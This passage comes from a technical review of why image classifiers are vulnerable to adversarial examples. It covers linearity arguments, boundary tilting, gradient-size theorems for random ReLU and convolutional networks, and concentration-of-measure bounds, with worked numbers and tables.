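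Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' convolutional networks became more vulnerable on enlarged CIFAR-10 images unless adversarial training prevented it. This is the best empirical evidence against Tanay and Griffin's argument. Their SVMs probably avoided the problem because they were strongly regularised, which pushes the weights towards the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. That difference looks the same at any resolution. Tanay and Griffin mention that less regularisation would have given better accuracy, so their test shows that larger images need not make a classifier more vulnerable, but not that ordinary training avoids the problem.

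The score can also fail to grow because of the data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Images with a vertical line are brighter by a tiny amount *a* at every pixel, and those with a horizontal line are darker by *a*. A linear classifier cannot detect the direction of the line, so it has to rely on brightness, and changing every pixel by *a* is enough to reach its boundary. If *a* is 0.1/√d, this change is 0.02 for a 5×5 image but only 0.002 for a 50×50 one.

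A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction of the line. On 2×2 images, fooling it takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are vulnerable when they are not flexible enough for the task. Their results with SVMs that distinguish 4s from 5s fit this explanation. With each image scaled to length 1, the average minimum ℓ2 distortion was 0.08 for a linear SVM, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one, and the more flexible SVMs also made fewer errors on unaltered digits. This partly supports the view that classifiers are too linear, but on this account they are vulnerable because they miss the features that matter, not because many small effects add up.

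### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples differently. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images barely vary without changing how it classifies them, and this tilt can bring the boundary very close to every image.

Suppose the averages of two classes lie at −1 and +1 on a horizontal axis, and the images hardly vary vertically. A vertical boundary halfway between the averages is 1 unit from each. If it tilts by 81°, it still separates the classes, but the distance falls to cos 81°, or about 0.16. The attacker then moves the image mostly up or down, to where no real images lie. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the vertical variance is a millionth of the horizontal variance, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers.

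They measured the tilt of their SVMs relative to a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average. On the 3s and 7s, the angle rose from 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. The error on test digits was lowest with intermediate regularisation. With weaker regularisation, the SVM overfitted and smaller perturbations could fool it.

The effect was even clearer on the half-noise images after Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of them with pure noise. The SVM's boundary tilted by only 3° with regularisation, but without it the SVM fitted every noise image, the boundary tilted by 87°, and faint perturbations that looked like random noise fooled the classifier. Both classifiers were linear and had d = 10,000, so the linear argument cannot explain the difference.

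Regularisation did not always help. After whitening, which rescales rare variations to the same size as common ones, the most accurate SVM misclassified only 1.5% of unaltered digits, but its boundary tilted by almost exactly 90°. A perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a curved version of the same problem, but did not test this. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compares two versions of LeNet on MNIST and reports that much stronger weight decay makes adversarial examples less of a problem, at least in simple cases. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of a maxout network's first-layer weights. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training digits, and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit.

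Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) presents boundary tilting as an objection to the claim that linearity is a sufficient explanation. It also cites evidence of adversarial examples among realistic images, which tilting into unused directions would not explain. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is no consensus and propose that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

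### How linear trained networks are

Goodfellow and colleagues had several reasons to think that deep networks are nearly linear. To make networks easier to train, designers favour parts such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's logits for one MNIST digit as ε grew, and the curves consisted of visibly straight pieces.

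If different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make similar mistakes. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified a digit attacked using the maxout network's gradient, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a much less linear RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. This supports the linear view, but some of the agreement may occur because certain digits look alike.

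A piecewise linear function is not linear over a long step, and the curvature of the loss limits FGSM on photographs. The linear approximation works better for small perturbations. At a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as those trained on PGD. If curvature mattered much at that budget, PGD training should have had an advantage.

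A linear function with a small slope is robust, so near-linearity alone does not make a network vulnerable. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the network is much closer to linear before it loses its robustness than afterwards.

For the same reason, an FGSM error rate is a poor measure of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under FGSM, on the grounds that more linear networks are more vulnerable. But the two logistic regressions for 3s and 7s are equally linear, and FGSM lowered their accuracy by 97 and 55 points.

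### Coordinated and random changes

The strongest part of the argument is the contrast between coordinated and random changes. If all weights have size m, FGSM shifts the score by εmd, while changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by only εm√d. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, FGSM shifts the score by 0.25 on MNIST and 47 on ImageNet, while random changes typically shift it by 0.009 and 0.12.

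Fawzi and colleagues proved that for any linear classifier, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the answer, by a factor proportional to the square root of the input dimension. If the noise may change the answer at most 1% of the time, their bounds put this factor between about 9 and 19 for a 784-pixel image. Their linear SVM for telling 4s from 5s tolerated random noise with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.97, 12 times the norm of its smallest adversarial perturbation (0.08). The ratio was about 11 for the quadratic SVM and 10 for the cubic one, so nonlinear classifiers can show a similar gap.

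An attacker does not need to control every direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that the smallest successful perturbation within k random directions is about √(d/k) times the minimum distortion. For a 224×224 photograph, that is 388 times for a single random direction but only 12 times for 1,000 of them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise and to classifiers whose boundaries are roughly flat near each image. It also explains that rounding pixel values rarely changes a classifier's answer because the rounding errors are not aligned with the weights.

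Attacks do not necessarily get easier as images get larger. On Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the attack needed about the same change per pixel as on the originals, while the √d rule implies that random noise would need about seven times as much per pixel as it did on the originals. The gap between attack and noise grows because the classifier for the larger digits resists noise better.

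## The argument from the size of the gradient

Larger images make a linear classifier easier to fool if its weights shrink slowly enough as the number of inputs, d, grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this reasoning to deep networks with the random weights they have before training. They proved that, in a wide range of these networks, the rise in loss that a one-step attack should cause grows like √d. Other researchers have proved that a single gradient step can change the answer of most random networks. These results are for untrained networks, so they matter for real classifiers only if training preserves enough of this behaviour.

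### The dual norm

Suppose the attacker may choose any perturbation δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The largest rise in the linearised loss is then

max g·δ = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. For FGSM, p is infinite and q is 1, which gives the rise of ε‖g‖₁ from the original derivation. An ℓ2 limit is its own dual. An ℓ1 limit restricts the total change to the image, so the attacker spends all of it on the pixel with the largest gradient entry. For the gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), the three cases are:

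| Limit on the perturbation | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm at most ε | (ε, −ε, ε) | 0.8ε |
| ℓ2 norm at most ε | (0.37ε, −0.91ε, 0.18ε) | 0.55ε |
| ℓ1 norm at most ε | (0, −ε, 0) | 0.5ε |

FGSM seems to do the most damage here, but the same ε allows a larger total change under an ℓ∞ limit. With budgets that stand for the same change per pixel, ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p), the difference disappears. If a typical gradient entry has size s, then ‖g‖_q is about d^(1/q)s, and the predicted rise is

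ε_∞ d^(1/p) · d^(1/q) s = ε_∞ d s

The exponents add up to 1 whichever norm limits the attack, so the gradient entries must shrink at least as fast as 1/d to keep the predicted damage constant on larger images.

The same approximation also describes adversarial training. The average of the loss before and after an attack is about J + (ε/2)‖g‖_q, so training on that average with FGSM images is much like ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks both ways at many strengths, and the two methods gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. This match shows that the approximation is good for small perturbations, but it cannot hold at the values of ε where one-step training collapses.

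### One neuron with many inputs

A single untrained neuron with output w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d has gradient w with respect to its input. Standard initialisation draws the weights at random with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The variance of the output is then (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d, the mean squared pixel value, which does not depend on image size. Designers want this because signals would otherwise grow or fade from layer to layer in a deep network.

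If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d. Adding up d of them gives

‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.80√d

FGSM therefore shifts the output by 0.80ε√d. A perturbation with random signs has a much smaller effect. The variance of its shift is ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), which is about ε², so the typical shift is ε at any image size. With ε = 8/255, the numbers are:

| Images | d | Average size of a weight | Shift from FGSM | Shift from random signs |
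|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.028 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.014 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.0021 | 9.7 | 0.03 |

If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the output is typically about 0.5 for all three image sizes. Reducing an output of 0.5 to zero takes a budget of 5.7/255 with 784 inputs, 2.9/255 with 3,072 and 0.41/255 with 150,528.

Smaller starting weights would not help, because they would shrink the output as much as the shift. In a deep network, they would also make the signal fade at each layer until the network could no longer learn.

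### The theorem for deep ReLU networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth does not depend on how many layers the network has or how wide they are. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- H1: Every neuron after the input has a ReLU that blocks its signal half of the time, regardless of the weights.
- H2: The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits the same layer twice.
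- H3: Each weight has mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron it feeds.
- H4: Weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: Weights on different connections that leave the same neuron are uncorrelated.

The 2 in H3 makes up for the half of the signals that the ReLUs block. This choice of variance, known as He initialisation, is common and satisfies H3 to H5 by design. H1 is only an approximation, though usually a good one before training.

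In a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and one logit, a change to one pixel can reach the logit along 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active, and zero otherwise. The derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel is the sum of these contributions.

Squaring that sum gives 5,000 squared terms and many products of two different paths. H4 and H5 make the products average out to zero. Each squared term averages

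(2/784 · 1/2) × (2/100 · 1/2) × (2/50 · 1/2) = 1/3,920,000

Multiplying by 5,000 leaves 1/784, or 1/d. The widths of the hidden layers cancel because a wider layer adds paths but makes the weights on each path smaller. A typical entry of the logit's gradient therefore has size 1/√d, and its ℓ1 norm grows like √d, as it does for the single neuron. The proof also includes a ReLU at the logit, which real networks usually don't have, but this changes the result only by a constant factor.

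Convolutional networks have a less regular pattern of connections, so the general proof uses a random walk that starts at the logit and moves backwards, following a randomly chosen incoming connection at each neuron. The probability that the walk ends at a given pixel equals the average squared derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. The walk always ends at some pixel, so these probabilities add up to 1. The ℓ2 norm of the logit's gradient is therefore about 1 for any image size and any arrangement of layers that meets the assumptions.

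For FGSM, the argument also requires the gradient to be spread over the whole image. A gradient with an ℓ2 norm of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of about 310 if its entries are Gaussian over all 150,528 values of a photograph, but only about 8 if they are confined to 100 values. The theorem rules out such concentration with a symmetry condition, which requires every pixel to have the same collection of paths to the output when paths are compared by the number of inputs to each neuron along them. The walk is then equally likely to end at any pixel. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly. Convolutional networks nearly meet it, but pixels at the edge of an image lie under fewer positions of each filter, which suitable padding can correct.

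The last step goes from logits to loss. The loss gradient is a weighted combination of the logit gradients, and the variance of each entry is about

((1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k²) / d

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. An untrained ten-class network that gives every class 10% has entries of typical size 0.95/√d. If a network gives the true class 99% and one other class the remaining 1%, the same logit gradients produce loss gradients about 67 times smaller.

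Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude from this formula that reducing ordinary errors is still a sensible defence. But a small loss gradient in a trained network may reflect high confidence more than robustness. The gradient of the margin between two logits, relative to the margin itself, is a better guide to the distance to the decision boundary.

### Average pooling, shortcuts and attention

Assumption H3 excludes several common parts of image classifiers. The shortcut connections in residual networks have a fixed weight of 1 rather than a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect their reasoning to extend to these networks but did not prove it. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together instead of only adding weighted inputs.

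Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with its mean, changes the result. A layer that averages a values gives each of them a weight of 1/a, whereas a random weight would typically be about 1/√a. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that pooling layers over a₁, …, aₙ values make the gradient smaller by a factor of √(a₁ × … × aₙ), so each 2×2 pooling layer halves it. If pooling alone reduces the whole picture to a single value per channel, the gradient entries shrink like 1/d and the √d growth disappears. The classifier that averages blocks of copied pixels avoids the growth for the same reason.

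To test this, they trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each of three kinds, which shrank the image by average pooling, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block) or strided convolution (which skips positions). Accuracy was about the same for all three. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, but less so than the theorem predicts. Training had made their gradients about ten times as large as they were at the start, which did not happen in the strided networks. The random starting weights therefore predict the trained gradient well for strided networks but badly for those with average pooling.

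### Why one step fools a random network

To cause an error, the attack also has to overcome the score for the current class. Several theorems address this directly for random networks with one output f(x), whose sign decides between two classes, and an input scaled to length √d.

The simplest case is a linear classifier whose weight vector points in a random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to any given image, so the image usually lies close to the decision boundary, at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. This distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that can change the classification.

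A deep network behaves in the same way only if its output is small, its gradient is not small, and the gradient changes little along the step. Suppose the output is 1, and the gradient has length 0.5 and changes by at most a third of that length within four units of the image. Moving against the original gradient then lowers the output by at least 1/3 per unit, so a step of four units lowers it by at least 4/3 and makes it negative. That step is 14% of the input's length for a digit-sized input and 1% for a photograph-sized one.

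The attacks in these theorems step along the gradient itself, while FGSM uses only its signs. The difference is small if the gradient entries are roughly Gaussian, because a sign step then produces about 80% of the predicted change from a gradient step of the same ℓ2 length. FGSM therefore needs a step about 25% longer to match it.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these results for fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack uses gradient flow, which recomputes the gradient continuously as the image moves, or gradient descent with very small steps, so it is not a one-step attack.

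The proof relies on each layer compressing its input so strongly that many combinations of neurons can still produce any small change in the layer's output. The gradient therefore stays large even if a few neurons switch off along the attacker's path. The proof does not show that the gradient keeps its direction, so an attacker may have to follow it as its direction changes. Because the network's output is at most about √(log d), a path not much longer than that is enough to change its sign.

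Bubeck and colleagues strengthened this result to a single step for networks with one hidden layer. For smooth activation functions, the result holds for any hidden-layer width that grows more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, the hidden layer must also be somewhat wider than the input. In the smooth case, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, while the curvature is about 1/√d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by about 3.6% with 784 inputs and 0.26% with 150,528. Random networks therefore become closer to linear over a step of this length as the number of inputs grows.

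Bubeck and colleagues bounded how many neurons a step switches on or off, because a ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its curvature is undefined. For a step of length 1 in a fixed direction, the chance that a given neuron switches is at most about 13% with 784 inputs and 1.3% with 150,528 inputs. The remaining neurons respond linearly, and the few that switch cannot change the gradient much. In this model, the same perturbation direction works for every input, although its sign may need to be reversed.

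The experiments suggest that the effect does not require very large networks. In networks with one hidden layer, when both the input dimension and the width were above about 50, a gradient step changed the sign for all 10,000 samples. As the dimension and width grew, the step size needed stayed about the same. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but had to be larger before every sample changed sign.

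### More layers, wider layers and convolutions

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the single-step result for any fixed number of fully connected layers, as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. They split the change in the gradient into one part per layer and showed that each part is small. The narrowest earlier layer matters most because it limits how many directions a small change to the image can take once it reaches later layers.

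This proof assumes that the narrowest layer, counting the input, has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. For one hidden layer and photograph-sized inputs, that is more than 10²⁵⁰ neurons if C is at least 1. The theorem therefore describes the limit of very wide networks and guarantees nothing for a network of any real size. The evidence that small networks behave this way comes from experiments.

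The argument also requires limited depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function. No small perturbation changes the answer of such a network, but it is useless as a classifier.

In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. Their result covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth whose layers all become wide as d grows, however fast they do so. The activation function can be almost any non-constant continuous function whose slope does not grow too quickly. The step must get longer as d grows for the success rate to approach 100%, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly, so the perturbation remains close to 1/√d of the input's length.

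Montanari and Wu's proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the direction in which the attack moves, not everywhere nearby. This direction is hard to analyze because it depends on the same random weights as the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the image determines which neurons are active only through its product with the first weight matrix. Once that product is known, the parts of the weights perpendicular to the image are still random. The gradient is therefore almost a Gaussian vector, unrelated to the image, so they can calculate how the output changes along it.

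They also explain why depth could protect against one-step attacks in particular. Adding layers makes a random network's output a rougher function of its input. If the network assigns a fair share of inputs to each class, it still has adversarial examples, but a single gradient step is less likely to find them.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, and theoretical results for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the geometry of rotations in high-dimensional space to prove that small adversarial perturbations exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width. The proof does not show how to find these perturbations, and the ones it guarantees are larger than 1/√d times the input's norm.

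Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps for smooth activation functions. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of constant length changes a random convolutional network's answer. Their main new tool is a proof that a random convolution cannot stretch any signal by more than a constant factor. This bound keeps the gradient from changing too fast.

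This theorem excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel think that similar ideas would cover it. It also requires that the number of channels does not increase too much from one layer to the next. Image classifiers often have a large increase in the first layer. The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, for example, go from 3 colour channels to 64. Whether the theorem covers such an increase depends on constants that the proof does not specify.

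### From random weights to trained classifiers

Some theorems cover trained networks, but only under restrictive conditions. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. They proved that these networks can generalise well and still be vulnerable to a single gradient step. The result depends on the weights hardly moving, but practical image classifiers usually learn features that differ greatly from their random starting point.

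Montanari and Wu describe another theorem, about two-layer ReLU networks that have learned to classify their whole training set. These networks are vulnerable if the number of training examples is at most about √d. This limit is 28 images for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at 224×224, far fewer than these datasets contain.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham scaled MNIST digits to length 28, trained fully connected networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, and attacked 1,000 digits with gradient descent. For most digits, a perturbation of a few units changed the answer. This matches the theory in order of magnitude, since the predicted distance is a modest multiple of 1. The experiment used only one image size, so it cannot test whether the relative distance shrinks like 1/√d.

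The DeepFool measurements on trained networks allow a rough comparison across datasets. For a random linear classifier with two classes, the average distance to the boundary is 0.80/√d of the image's length:

| Dataset | Random linear classifier | Trained networks, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.8% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 0.21% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

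The trained digit classifiers are four to seven times as robust as the random one, while the trained photograph classifiers are about as robust as a random one. The photograph result is surprising, because training should keep images away from the classifier's boundary.

The agreement on ImageNet may be partly a coincidence. Each photograph has 999 boundaries, one for each wrong class, and the nearest is closer than a typical one. Most wrong classes may therefore be much further away in the trained classifiers than in a random one. The table also compares different tasks and architectures, so the agreement does not establish that random weights caused the vulnerability.

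Experiments that change only the resolution test the √d rule more directly, and their results are mixed. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the loss gradient of ordinarily trained networks grew like √d on test images, but not on training images late in training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from their training images, networks return to behaving as they did with their starting weights. This would explain why copying pixels makes networks more fragile, since ordinary training does little to make a network ignore differences between copies of a pixel when those differences never occur in its data.

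In the 2026 experiments on shrunken photographs, by contrast, the change per pixel needed to fool a network fell more slowly than 1/√d on one task and faster for some networks on another. Random weights alone cannot explain that difference.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that one statistical property of random gradients persists after training. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was almost exactly proportional to its ℓ2 norm, as one would expect if the entries were uncorrelated and equally variable. This helps explain why defences against ℓ2 attacks also protected these networks against ℓ∞ attacks. The proportionality describes how the gradient is spread over the pixels, but not how large it is compared with the margin.

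The theory is least accurate about whether one step is enough. In the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, the gradient changes over an FGSM step by a fraction roughly equal to ε divided by the typical pixel value, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For photographs at ε = 16/255, that fraction is about 13%, so a one-step attack should do nearly as well as an iterative one. But on an ordinarily trained Inception v3, the one-step attack reached only 19% of the iterative attack's loss. Training had made the loss much more curved than it would be with random weights.

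Adversarial training on one-step attacks widens this gap. Networks trained this way resist a single step but not many, which Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge is still hard to explain in theory. Random weights can explain why networks are fragile when training begins, and probably some of the fragility that remains after ordinary training. They do not predict how robust a trained classifier will be, or how much of its vulnerability a one-step attack will reveal.

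## The argument from high-dimensional geometry

The theorems about random networks depend on how the weights are initialised, but a more general argument makes no assumptions about the network. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a fixed share of the volume. If images filled the space of possible pixel values evenly, every classifier would therefore have adversarial examples, whatever its design or training. The geometry is correct, but real images are far from evenly spread, so the argument does not prove that classifiers of real images are vulnerable.

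### Distances on a sphere

On a globe with a radius of 1, the points within 0.1 of the southern hemisphere cover 55% of the surface: the hemisphere itself and a narrow strip north of the equator. In more dimensions, that strip holds far more of the sphere. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. A random point's height above or below the equator is one of those coordinates, so when d is large, nearly all points lie close to the equator:

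| Dimension d | Share of the sphere within 0.1 of the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 784 | 99.7% |
| 3,072 | all but about 1 point in 70 million |

A distance of 0.1 is short here, since two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

The result holds for any set that covers half the sphere, whatever its shape. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, no such set comes within 0.1 of fewer points than a hemisphere does. Mathematicians call this phenomenon concentration of measure. It also applies to smaller sets. If a set covers 1% of the sphere, the other points are on average at most about 2.33/√d away from it, and a round cap reaches this maximum. The maximum is 0.083 for d = 784 and 0.006 for d = 150,528.

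### Two concentric spheres

If the small set consists of the points that a classifier gets wrong, almost every correctly classified point has an error nearby. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task. The classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that if it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

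Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers and d = 500 that made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it with up to 1,000 gradient steps, keeping each point on its sphere so that the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.23, so errors could be much further away only if they were even rarer. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error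 rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical limit.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It squares its hidden values and adds them up, so it effectively calls a point "inner" if

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5. On the inner sphere, the zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. For a random point it is 0.80, give or take about 0.02, and the network is almost never wrong. But an attacker can shift the point's weight towards the coordinates with a coefficient of 1.1, and a move of about 0.36 is enough to push the sum above 1.

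The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on an unlimited supply of points, all 500 coefficients fell in that range and it had no adversarial examples on either sphere. With one million training points, most coefficients were outside the range, although the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. Errors on this task are therefore avoidable even in high dimension, but any that a classifier makes will be close to most points unless errors are extremely rare.

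On MNIST digits, the geometry allows much more robustness than networks achieve. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but is an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from an image. The set lies at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of images, but its errors were 1.3 away on average, about five times closer than the hypothetical set.

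### A bound for the cube of possible images

Images scaled to values between 0 and 1 lie in a d-dimensional cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube that also covers classifiers without any errors. It needs a limit on how densely a class is packed. Let U be the highest density of the class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

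1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from its proof.

A safe image is one that the classifier labels correctly and that is more than ε away from any point it labels differently. The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian random vector gives a random point of the cube, and this mapping shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). An isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian vectors then implies that at least a fraction Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube lies within ε of the points with other labels. This leaves a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) for safe images, so the share of the class's images that are safe is at most U times this bound.

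The dimension does not appear in this bound. A classifier that looks only at the top left pixel, and calls an image bright if that pixel is above 0.5, shows why. Changing the pixel by slightly more than 0.5 always suffices to reverse the answer, however many other pixels the image has. The ℓ2 distance stays the same on larger images, but the MSE shrinks like 1/d. If γ is the MSE, then ε² = dγ and the bound becomes

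1 − U · exp(−πdγ) / (2π√(dγ))

For U = 1 and an MSE of 10⁻⁴, which is an RMS change of 2.6/255, it gives:

| Image size | d | Share of images misclassified or with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | at least 56% |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | at least 89% |
| 64×64, colour | 12,288 | at least 99.7% |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | over 99.99% |

The bound also applies to a perfect classifier, because the theorem covers any change that moves an image out of its original class, even if the changed image really belongs to another class. If the classes filled the cube side by side, most images would be a short distance from an image that a person would also classify differently.

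Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. If the classifier assigns at least a share V of the cube to that class, the attacker needs at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) of extra ℓ2 distance. With 30 classes that have equal shares of the cube, this is 1.04 at any image size. That nearly doubles the distance corresponding to an MSE of 10⁻⁴ on 64×64 images, but adds only 15% to it on 400×400 images. This result also requires U to stay bounded as d grows.

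### Theorems with other assumptions

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the limit on density with an assumption about how images are generated. They assume that a smooth function turns k independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that a change of length 1 in those numbers moves the image by at most L. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least 83% of images have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 2L. When images are scaled to a typical length of √k, this distance is at most about 2L/√k of the image's length. For L = 1, the bound is 20% with k = 100 and 2% with k = 10,000.

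The relevant dimension is the number of inputs to g, not the number of pixels. The theorem also implies that if people really are robust to small perturbations, then no function that is both smooth and high-dimensional in this sense can describe natural images.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume instead that the data are concentrated, meaning that most inputs lie close to any set that contains at least half of them. They also assume that the classifier gets some fixed share of inputs wrong, such as 1%. Slightly expanding the region of misclassified inputs then covers half of all inputs, and slightly expanding it again covers nearly all of them. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues, they count a perturbed input as adversarial only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the perturbed input itself, whose correct label may differ from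 the original's, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem covers many distributions, including any in which the input values are independent. In the independent case, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √d of the d values. But the values of neighbouring pixels are not independent, and the researchers leave open whether images have the concentration property.

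### Images are not spread out

An image drawn evenly from the cube looks like television static, because each pixel is unrelated to the next. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and this alone confines them to a tiny part of the cube. The possible values of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, fill a square of area 1, but if the pixels never differ by more than 0.05, they fill only a band of area just under 0.1. A row of d pixels in which each is within 0.05 of the one before fills at most 0.1^(d−1) of the cube. The density U must then be at least 10^(d−1), which is far more than enough to make the cube bound useless.

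Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robust classification actually requires something like this. They scale all inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error of at most δ under ℓ2 attacks of size ε, then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of the images must lie in a set with a volume of at most

C · exp(−dε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. With classes of equal size, a similar condition holds for every class. Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", since concentration of measure means nearly the opposite.

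A safe image must be at least ε from the surface of its class's region, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. If the region is a ball of radius 1, the safe images lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 and d = 12,288 dimensions, the smaller ball has 0.99^12,288 of the volume, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴, so a class spread evenly over the region would have almost no safe images.

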